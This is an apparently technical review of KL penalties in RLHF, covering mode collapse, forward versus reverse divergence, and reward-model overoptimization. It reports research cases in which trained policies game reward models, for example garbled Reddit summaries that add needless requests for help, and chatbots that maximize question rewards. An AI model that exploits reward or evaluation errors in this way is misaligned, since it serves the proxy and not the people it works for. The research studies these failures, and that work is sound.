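Readers debated this argument online, and some doubted that anybody should want a varied policy. One critic held that training should usually converge to zero entropy, because the optimal action isn't random and a model should give whichever output looks best given its beliefs. Where variety is useful, this critic would reward it directly. For example, somebody who wants ten different attempts at a problem can reward each attempt for succeeding if the earlier ones failed. The critic considered staying close to web text a roundabout way to get the same result, and valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

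Slowing the policy's changes to keep the reward model reliable is part of the reward-model reason for the penalty. Penalizing distance from a frozen model serves that purpose only partly, because it limits how far the policy moves but not how fast. It would work better if developers also collected new comparisons and updated the reference model from time to time.

Another participant thought it very important that the trained policy remain a conditional of the original model, meaning the original distribution updated on some condition. This was partly because the participant doubted that people will ever be able to give good feedback on something as complex as whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, staying close to existing data protects against their mistakes. The participant also argued that closeness to data is a principled goal for anyone who wants a model that predicts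 the world. A related defense of the paper was that web text may already roughly match human preferences, and that using a reward model to adjust this text is easier than using one to define good behavior from scratch.

There was also a practical objection that if training changes the policy only a little, any method that raises reward and controls the change should work, and well-tuned PPO can do without the penalty. The reply was that clipping and early stopping act as implicit KL penalties, so they still amount to updating a prior. Ziegler and colleagues trained a sentiment policy using PPO without the penalty, and it ended in repeated nonsense. This is a partial counterexample to the objection, because the run went on for many updates and the objection was about small changes.

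Some of these people wanted different things from a language model. Randomness has little value in itself to somebody who thinks of the model as an agent choosing actions, while somebody who thinks of it as a model of what people write wants the probabilities themselves. Experiments can't decide between these aims, but they can show whether people give reliable feedback on hard questions, whether PPO's own limit is enough, and whether the penalty preserves variety, as the paper's defense of it assumes.

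### What a loss of variety costs

The penalty for losing variety follows from the definition of KL(π,ρ). Suppose a policy π keeps only some of the reference model ρ's responses, whose total probability under ρ is p, and does not change their relative probabilities. Each response it keeps becomes 1/p times as probable, so the log ratio is −log p for every response π can produce. The divergence is the average of these log ratios, so it is also −log p. Dymetman proves that no other policy confined to the same responses has a lower divergence.

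Losing half of all responses, by probability, therefore produces a divergence of 0.69 nats. Losing 90% produces 2.3 nats, and losing 99% produces 4.6. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats in their sentiment task, which is enough to keep only one response in 22,000. The penalty, in points of reward, is the divergence multiplied by β. At β = 0.1, the penalty for losing half of all responses is 0.07 points. The loss is worthwhile if the remaining half scores better by more than that, a difference that corresponds to people preferring it 52% of the time.

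As in the reversed-reward example, a policy can narrow its subject matter while diverging little from the reference model, as long as its wording stays varied. If 1% of the reference model's stories have a certain plot, telling only stories with that plot adds just 4.6 nats of divergence. A reader would quickly notice this kind of collapse, but a moderate penalty would hardly discourage it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimal policy does too, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows those probabilities to be tiny. In the four-response example at β = 0.2, the guarantee holds even though the ordinary response falls from 89% of outputs to about one in 270 million.

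The penalty fully preserves the starting model's odds between two responses only if they have equal scores. With β = 0.1, a difference of half a point multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by almost 150. A learned reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so small errors in its scores can remove variety that people would have liked to keep. The argument for preserving variety doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, but how much variety is preserved in practice partly does.

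*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. The penalty opposes that pressure without removing it, so developers must tune it carefully. The paper instead proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability. Rare outcomes then count for more, and the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so an outcome with twice the reward appears twice as often. Developers can still add a KL penalty to keep the policy near a reference model, but they no longer need it to prevent collapse.

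### Reversing the divergence

Another possible remedy is to swap the two models in the divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π,ρ), is the reverse KL. Swapping the models gives the forward KL, KL(ρ,π), which averages over the reference model's outputs and is much more sensitive to outputs missing from the policy. If a policy reduces half of the reference model's outputs, by probability, to a combined share of one in a million, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 6.2. If the policy drops them entirely, the reverse KL is still 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite. For this reason, people often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning that a policy can keep it low while covering only a few peaks of the distribution, and forward KL as "mass covering".

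GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this intuition doesn't transfer well to reinforcement learning with a penalty. The intuition assumes that the model is trained to match a fixed target, but penalized training has no fixed target, because changing the penalty changes which policy is optimal.

The four-response example shows how much this matters. With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

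π(y) = β ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The two penalties give these shares:

| Response | Score | Reference model | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.2 | Forward KL, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 89% | 41% | 11% | <0.001% | 2.2% |
| Good | 2 | 10% | 34% | 1.7% | <0.001% | 0.3% |
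| Fluent but wrong | 4 | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Gibberish | 8 | <0.001% | <0.001% | 87% | 98% | 97% |

At β = 0.2, the forward penalty preserves variety better, since the ordinary response keeps 2.2% of the probability, compared with practically none under the reverse penalty. But at β = 1, gibberish makes up 87% of outputs under the forward penalty, while the reverse penalty blocks it almost completely. Keeping gibberish under 5% requires a β of about 7.3 with the forward penalty and only about 0.3 with the reverse one. According to the fluency reason, the penalty should keep text both coherent and varied, but in this example each direction of the divergence does only one of these well.

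Neither direction makes a rare good answer common. Suppose two correct solutions to a problem have the same score, and the reference model writes one of them 1,000 times as often as the other. Both formulas leave that ratio unchanged. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally in its revised abstract that, with weak penalties and equal rewards, both directions tend to specify concentrated targets. Whether this counts as collapse depends on what kind of variety people want. The policy meets the standard of Korbak and colleagues because it keeps the original balance between the two solutions, but it fails somebody who hopes to see both in ten attempts. This supports the critic who thought staying close to web text was a poor way to get ten different samples. To get that kind of variety, GX-Chen and colleagues use a method they call MARA, which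 changes the target so that it has several peaks.

### Experiments with different penalties

Much of the recent evidence comes from tasks with answers that a program can check. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares several penalty strengths on planning tasks. Without a penalty, the variety of outputs kept declining during training. Adding one preserved some of the model's original variety but made it less accurate on the training problems. The paper's analysis suggests that this tradeoff is worthwhile when the starting model is capable. Staying close to a weak starting model can hinder learning, which may be why teams have reached opposite conclusions about whether to use the penalty.

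*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares the two directions of the penalty, partly by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@k roughly measures useful variety, since more attempts help little if they are all alike. It fell both with a reverse KL penalty and with no KL penalty. On problems outside the training domain, models trained with the reverse penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Both single-attempt accuracy and Pass@k improved with a forward KL penalty or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that combines the two directions. Models trained with the forward penalty also produced several styles of solution, while those trained with the reverse penalty produced only one.

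These results favor the forward penalty more than the four-response table suggests, but the settings differ. The table assumes a reward model that gives gibberish the highest score. A program that checks mathematical answers gives gibberish no reward, so the forward penalty's main weakness rarely matters. The forward penalty also trains the policy on the reference model's outputs, which would help it retain the ability to solve problems from other domains.

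Forward KL can fail badly in other kinds of training. In *CRISP* (2026), a model learns to reason more briefly through self-distillation, in which one version of a model serves as the teacher for another. With reverse KL, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 95.7% on the MATH-500 set of problems and 75.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With forward KL, it scored 5.7% and 0.4%, and wrote until it reached the 30,000-token limit. The symmetric measure trained stably. The divergence in this case is the training objective rather than a restraint on the pursuit of reward, so the result is weak evidence about which penalty to use in RLHF.

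The failure in *CRISP* shows that minimizing a divergence doesn't always keep a model from degenerating. This bears on a broader claim by Korbak and colleagues, that penalized training succeeds because it minimizes a divergence. They argue that maximizing reward alone makes a model degenerate, whereas methods that fit a model to a target distribution without maximizing a reward work well. The method they cite uses forward KL and had results comparable to penalized reinforcement learning.

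Forward KL is also hard to use for matching the posterior π*, because it requires samples from π*, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes drawing them as intractable. A forward penalty relative to the reference model is easy to compute because developers can sample from that model. In principle, they could also obtain samples from π* by sampling from the reference model and discarding failures, but this becomes impractically slow when acceptable outputs are rare.

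### When the policy cannot match the target

The Bayesian argument describes the target, but training may not reach it. Dymetman studies this problem for rewards that are 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model restricted to valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In theory, even a very small penalty therefore preserves all the variety among valid outputs, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about −log p nats, where p is the share of the reference model's outputs that are valid. With no penalty, every policy that produces only valid outputs scores the same, including one that always produces the same output.

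Real networks may be unable to represent that target. Dymetman illustrates the consequences with an example small enough to compute exactly. Each output is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine whose first and last tokens match are valid, and about 35% of the reference model's outputs are valid. The policy's third token can depend only on the second, so the policy can't copy the first token directly.

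With β = 0.5, the policy spread its outputs over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, which it can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. The entropy fell from about 3.1 nats near the reference model to 0.04 at the smallest β, compared with 2.0 for the ideal target. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the limits of the policy. When β is small, an increase in validity outweighs any loss of variety, and a limited policy can most easily produce valid outputs reliably by memorizing a few.

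This explains the fall from nine valid sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A policy that copies the previous token can write all three repeated-token sequences and still be valid every time. It also diverges less from the reference model than a policy that writes only one of them, so it scores higher on the penalized objective at every β. The fall from three to one must therefore come from the optimization procedure, which failed to find the best available policy. The same paper reports that collapse also occurred at small β with a policy that could represent the target exactly, which also suggests that the optimization procedure is the cause.

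Dymetman recommends objectives that reward covering the whole target, and in the example the policy that minimizes the forward KL from the target stays much closer to it. But only 39% of that policy's outputs are valid, barely more than the reference model's 35%. That might be acceptable in a poet's assistant, where variety is useful, but the collapsed policy would be better for a program that needs a valid output every time.

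## A reward model that can be trusted only near its training data

Even if labelers judged everything people care about in a response, the reward model would still have to learn their judgments from a limited range of examples. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace overoptimization to training the reward model on the starting model's responses and then using it to score those of a policy that keeps moving away from that model.

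As the policy diverges from the reference model, labels for the kind of response it writes can quickly become scarce. If a policy writes only one kind of response, and the reference model gives that kind a total probability of p, the divergence is at least −log p nats, as shown earlier. Suppose labelers have compared 50,000 pairs of responses from the reference model. If −log p is 5, about 670 of those 100,000 responses are of the kind the policy now writes. If it is 10, only four or five are, and if it is 15, probably none are.

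A reward model can score unfamiliar kinds of text correctly by generalizing from the text it was trained on. Missing labels are a smaller problem than the policy's training, which searches for high scores. The reward model will rate some unfamiliar responses too high and others too low. These errors would roughly cancel out over a random sample, but training the policy makes the overrated responses more probable.

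### Chatbots trained on a fixed set of conversations

Jaques and colleagues faced a version of this problem in 2019. They had people chat online with more than 40 dialogue models, and saved 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. A program then computed rewards from the text, giving credit, for example, when the user's next message was cheerful or long, or contained "ha", and when the model asked a question. New models had to learn only from these saved conversations, without trying out replies on people.

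The team used Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each possible next word, meaning the future reward expected after choosing it. The target for each estimate is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best word that could follow. The vocabulary had 20,000 words, and the saved conversations covered only a tiny fraction of their possible combinations, so most estimates had little or no data behind them. The highest estimate therefore tends to be too high. If all 20,000 words had a true value of zero and each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4. That inflated value then enters the target for the previous word, so the error spreads backward through the conversation.

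In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try the overrated word, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. A model that learns from saved conversations can't do this. RLHF with a frozen reward model has a similar weakness. The policy can try any response, but the same reward model that overrates the response also scores it, so trying it doesn't expose the mistake.

Jaques and colleagues therefore penalized divergence from a language model they had pretrained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Such a model gives most words a very low probability at any given point, so the penalty discourages choosing an implausible word because its estimated value is inflated. Plausible words are more likely to occur in the saved conversations, so their value estimates are more likely to be based on data. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques,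 Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 45,179 pairs. They call the problem extrapolation error and note that value estimates can be arbitrarily bad for responses missing from the data.

In both studies, new users chatted with the models and rated them from 1 to 7. Each study tested more than one penalized model, and the table shows the two that both studies included.

| Study | Model | Quality | Fluency | Diversity |
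|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| 2019 | Q-learning with penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 |
| 2019 | Ψ-learning with penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 |
| 2020 | Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| 2020 | Q-learning, no penalty | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| 2020 | Q-learning with penalty | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 |
| 2020 | Ψ-learning with penalty | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 |

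In both studies, users rated the penalized models significantly higher overall than the unpenalized ones. But in the 2020 study, they rated the pretrained model above every model trained with reinforcement learning, so by that measure the penalty limited the damage from training without making the training worthwhile. The penalized models drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users, which the rewards measured. They also repeated themselves more than the pretrained model, and the team suspected that they had narrowed to a few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in a small dataset.

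These ratings can't separate the two reasons for the penalty. The 2020 paper gives both in one sentence: the penalty combats extrapolation error and keeps the model close to realistic language. Without the penalty, the model asked a question in every turn, made each reply as long as possible, and wrote phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The reward for questions came from a simple rule that gave half a point for a question word and half for a question mark. The rule scored these replies correctly but didn't check whether they made sense, so this failure fits the fluency reason.

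Two other models in the studies are more informative, though they support different conclusions. One had no penalty but used pessimistic value estimates. The team ran the value network several times with random parts switched off and kept the lowest result, which should reduce overestimation where data is scarce. This barely changed the quality ratings, so either the correction was too crude or overestimation was only part of the problem. The other model drew candidate words from the pretrained model and chose the one with the highest estimated value. Its candidates were plausible, yet users gave it the lowest fluency ratings in both studies, 1.87 and 1.49. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues explained that the value network had moved so far from the pretrained model that its estimates for ordinary language had become unrealistic.

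### Fresh labels and reweighted labels

If outdated training data causes the problem, developers can update the data as well as restrain the policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by training policies both offline and online. In the offline version, labelers compared only outputs of the starting model. In the online version, they also compared outputs of the policy as it changed, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during training. The schedule called for three quarters of the new comparisons by the halfway point. Both versions kept the KL penalty, so the experiment shows what fresh labels add to the penalty but doesn't test whether they can replace it.

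For the style tasks, fresh labels made almost no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied at 50% for sentiment, and the online policy won 52% to 48% for descriptiveness. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy won 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit comparison, with no explanation of why this differs from the results table. The researchers also found that the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries of Reddit posts.

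They suggest that the tasks differed because style takes little data to learn. Policies trained with 5,000 labels did about as well as those with 20,000, presumably because a pretrained network already represents sentiment well and needs only a few examples to recognize what labelers want. Judging whether a summary is accurate is harder to learn. The style policies may also have had less opportunity to leave the labeled range, since the team adjusted β to hold their divergence at 6 or 10 nats. The summarization policies had a fixed β and no set limit on divergence.

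The result for summaries is less certain than it looks from the percentages. In the same comparisons, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance variation between training runs can produce differences this large, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the runs. The online policy did win by a similar margin on both datasets, which is some evidence that its advantage was real.

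Winning these votes also doesn't guarantee a better summary. The labelers overvalued copied sentences, and training a reward model on fresh labels makes it better at predicting the labelers' judgments, including their mistakes. Collecting labels during training made those mistakes harder to catch. The labeling company checked its workers by mixing in questions with known answers, but it had built these from the starting model's outputs, so they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so the following year.

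Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's outputs would not fully solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues show that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. They assume that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so it has to be wrong somewhere. Training it on the starting model's outputs favors accuracy on responses that the starting model writes often over accuracy on those it rarely writes. Once the policy starts to write the rare ones, a differently trained reward model would predict people's preferences better.

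Their remedy reuses the old labels. They weight each comparison according to how much more probable its two responses have become under the current policy, retrain the reward model with those weights, and continue training. The resulting policies did better than standard PPO both at summarizing Reddit posts and as chatbots. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, and reports that the policy's true reward improved faster. If the penalty's only purpose were to keep text fluent, there would be little reason to expect these gains from changing the reward model.

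Reweighting becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the starting model. If both responses in a comparison are 1,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, the comparison gets a weight of a million, and a few labels can determine the result. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. They also keep the KL penalty, which helps prevent such extreme weights.

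### Training past the best summaries

Stiennon and colleagues directly measured what happens when a policy trains too hard against a reward model. They used PPO to train policies against an earlier version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, and varied β to control how far each policy moved from the starting model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for the same posts, so the team could check the reward model's predictions against the labelers' preferences.

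With a strong penalty, people liked the summaries more as the reward model's scores rose. With weaker penalties, people's preference fell behind the reward model's predictions and then began to drop. Eventually, policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less. This is worse than having an uninformative reward model, because further training selects for bad summaries. Later studies measured the same pattern in more detail with simulated labelers.

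The reward model in this experiment had learned from about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of them included a summary by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats from its starting model. No other model that supplied summaries had moved much more than 3 nats from its own starting point. Policies trained against this reward model soon went further:

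| β | Divergence from the supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

The most extreme policy diverged from the starting model by about 250 nats. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the project, adds that the best summaries scored near the 99th percentile of human-written ones. Policies that went beyond this point earned scores that almost no human-written summary had received. If the reward model can be trusted only near its training data, trouble should begin at about this point, although a score within the usual range can also be wrong.

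The garbled summaries from the 250-nat policy still kept the gist of each post, but they also show what kind of text the reward model had come to score highly. In one post, a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics asked whether it was too late. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The age and the subject are right, but the man had not refused to start. The other summaries are also long and follow the same template, in which somebody stubbornly does something, this harms some part of life, and the writer begs for help.

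Some of these habits match biases that the team found when testing its reward models on ordinary summaries. The team added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about 66% of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and many asked for advice, so a request for help was usually a good sign in the training data. The extreme policy added such a request to nearly everything. The reward models also favored length. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. These biases do little harm in ordinary summaries, but a policy can earn reward by exaggerating them.

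The fluency reason could also explain why the penalty is needed at this extreme. The summaries had at most about 48 tokens, so a divergence of 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, and even a weak penalty on unnatural language would discourage such writing. The samples don't show what the summaries looked like when people's preference first began to fall. If those summaries were still well written, only the reward-model reason would explain the decline.

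For its final reward models, the team added about 12,000 comparisons involving the three policies in the table above. With β = 0.05, the smaller final policy ended 18 nats from the starting model and the larger one 14, so labelers had seen summaries from policies at least that far from it. People preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. This result reflects both the new labels and the penalty, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Two policies can be equally far from the starting model and still write quite differently, so the labels may not have covered everything the final policies wrote.

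### Agreement between the reward model and labelers

Stiennon and colleagues also checked how well their final reward models predicted people's choices between two summaries by the same model. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed, with standard errors for the labelers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Model that wrote both summaries | 6.7B reward model and labelers | 1.3B reward model and labelers | Two labelers |
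|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 70.8% | 65.8% | 68.6% ± 1.7 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 69.7% | 67.5% | 70.8% ± 2.6 |
| 6.7B policy after RLHF | 62.3% | 57.4% | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the larger reward model's advantage over guessing fell from about 20 points to 12. This is consistent with the reward-model reason, but agreement among labelers also fell by about as much, so two summaries by the trained policy may be harder to tell apart. The researchers' own choices support this. They agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, which were between two varied samples from one trained policy.

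A rough calculation suggests that most of the larger reward model's apparent loss of accuracy comes from disagreement among labelers. It assumes that one summary in every pair is better and that each labeler independently picks it with the same probability. Labelers who agree 70.8% of the time then pick the better summary 82% of the time, and those who agree 60.4% of the time pick it 73% of the time. To match the agreement rates in the table, the reward model would have to pick the better summary in about 81% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model and 77% of pairs from the trained policy. But the agreement rate between labelers on the policy's summaries is so uncertain that, within one standard error, the 77% could be anything from 72% to 91%.

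The smaller reward model does worse on the same calculation, falling from 77% to 66%. Exploitation would suggest the opposite, because the team had trained the policy against the larger reward model, giving the policy the most opportunity to exploit that model's errors. The larger model may just be better at close comparisons.

These results are compatible with the overoptimization experiment, because comparing two summaries by the same policy can't reveal a fault they share. If every summary ended with a needless plea for help, the reward model and the labelers could still agree on which of two was better. The comparison with human-written summaries would expose the fault. The policy in the agreement test was also only 14 nats from its starting model, and people liked its summaries.

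The reward model also did well on summaries of news articles, though it had learned only from summaries of Reddit posts. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). The news summaries came from a supervised model that had not been trained to raise the reward model's scores. A reward model can therefore be reliable on unfamiliar text, but it is more likely to be unreliable when training has selected the text for its high score.

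The penalty itself is a poor way to pick out a policy's better summaries. It favors text to which the supervised model assigns high probability, but when the team used that probability to choose between two summaries by the trained policy, the choice matched the labelers' only 47% of the time, no better than chance. If the penalty improves quality at this stage, it must do so by keeping the policy's summaries within the range where the reward model can distinguish good ones from bad ones.

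## Whether distance from the starting model tracks the reward model's errors

If the penalty is meant to keep text fluent, the KL divergence is a fairly direct measure, because garbled text is improbable under the reference model however the reward model scores it. If the penalty is meant to keep the reward model accurate, the divergence is a proxy for the size of the reward model's errors on the policy's outputs, which nobody can observe during training. It is a good proxy only if those errors grow with the divergence, and they don't necessarily. A policy might diverge by 14 nats through changes in wording that the reward model scores correctly, or by 3 nats through a shift to a kind of response that the reward model overrates.

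### A reward model in place of the labelers

Measuring how errors grow with distance takes many comparisons, which are expensive to collect from human labelers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. They scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1 and to average zero for the starting policy.

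They optimized with PPO and also with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The starting model writes n responses, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the divergence grew, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fit these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

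PPO: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty's coefficient.)

Under the PPO formula, the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, so a policy that was best at 20 nats would be no better than the starting model at about 148 nats. If the formula holds, developers don't need to find the best divergence precisely, because the curve is quite flat near the peak. Stopping at half the best divergence keeps 95% of the gain, and going to twice the best divergence keeps 92%.

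Within one method, the divergence predicted the decline well. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. When policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters were trained against the same proxy, their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, although one might expect a larger policy to find the proxy's faults sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula even fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

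Simple noise in the proxy wouldn't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so half of the gain in proxy score is real, and the gold score keeps rising however hard one optimizes. A fall requires a different kind of error, and Gao and colleagues mostly blame the proxy's failures outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might reward length far beyond the point where it helps. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately, but it is what one would expect if the penalty works by keeping the reward model reliable.

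### What the penalty added to stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty. They varied the penalty coefficient in one experiment, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score. Penalized runs followed the same gold curve as unpenalized ones but stopped at a smaller divergence, so they call the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping".

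This result is less surprising given that the penalized objective is designed to find the policy with the highest proxy score at a given divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, but quality did not improve with it.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that, at a given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty writes better responses than one trained without it. Staying close may still be worthwhile, since a policy that stops near the right divergence keeps most of its gain. A developer with no gold model can't tell where the gold score peaks, and a penalty makes the run settle at some distance. The experiment also doesn't test whether the penalty preserves variety, because the gold model scores each response separately, so a policy that always wrote the same excellent answer would still get a top score.

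The equivalence between the penalty and early stopping may also not be general. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to them. PPO's own limit on each update still slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model, and they don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader had expected the penalty and early stopping to differ. Another asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence, which is hard to judge by comparing graphs.

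### Best-of-n sampling and the meaning of a nat

A policy selected by best-of-n sampling has a divergence that can be worked out without any measurement. Let F be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by nFⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of this factor over the winning responses gives

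KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

as long as no candidates tie. Choosing the best of 64 responses produces a divergence of 3.2 nats. Choosing the best of 2,048, the most that Stiennon and colleagues tried, produces only 6.6.

Stiennon and colleagues' final PPO policies moved much further from the starting model. Even the closer one diverged by 14 nats, and best-of-n sampling would need about 3.3 million candidates per post to match that. Yet when a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy had the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. Stiennon and colleagues mention this in an appendix without the data, but Gao and colleagues found much the same with gold scores. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve and to overoptimize. When gold scores were plotted against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO eventually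 reached a higher peak.

Best-of-n sampling changes the probability of a response only according to its score. PPO adjusts weights that all responses share, so it also changes many things unrelated to the reward. Suppose a typical response has 20 places where two wordings are equally good and the reference model chooses either with equal probability. A policy that comes to always use the same wording in each place has a divergence of 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, but its responses are as good as before. A policy that writes only one kind of response, which made up 5% of the reference model's outputs, has a divergence of 3 nats. If the reward model overrates that kind, the second policy is much worse than the first despite its smaller divergence.

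Gao and colleagues conclude that the divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. This limits the reward-model reason for the penalty. A team can learn from its own earlier runs that quality tends to fall after a certain number of nats, but a team with a different method or reward model can't safely rely on that number.

### How much divergence the comparisons can support

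More training data should make a reward model reliable over a wider range. Gao and colleagues confirmed that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. They found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

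Aouad and colleagues model each response's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference model can then improve the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. The data set a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest. The policy therefore can't do better than finding the best of those 2M, which is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. The smaller limit applies, so allowing more than roughly log 2M nats gains nothing. Aouad and colleagues reduce this figure to allow for comparisons that are irrelevant to the prompt, but ten times as many comparisons still support only 2.3 more nats.

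To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the result is not strong evidence for √(log M) over log M. Both curves imply that the returns to data diminish very quickly.

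The theory is more optimistic than real training in one respect. Its ideal proxy gives an average score to any response that nobody has compared, so divergence beyond the limit is wasted but harmless. A neural network extrapolates from the responses it has seen and may give an unfamiliar one a very high score. The experiments also don't show what happens at the distances that PPO policies often reach, because they only selected among the reference model's own samples, and best-of-8,192 sampling has a divergence of about 8 nats.

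### Rare responses with enormous scores

All of these experiments concern typical reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what the KL penalty can guarantee in the worst case, when the reward is the sum of a response's true value and an error. The answer depends on how often the reference model writes responses with extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases, and light-tailed otherwise.

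If the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. For example, a policy can raise the combined probability of the responses that score above a high threshold t to 10/t, which adds about 10 points or more to the average reward. The table shows the resulting divergence for a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding t is 1/t², and for a light tail, in which it is e⁻ᵗ.

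| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after the change | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
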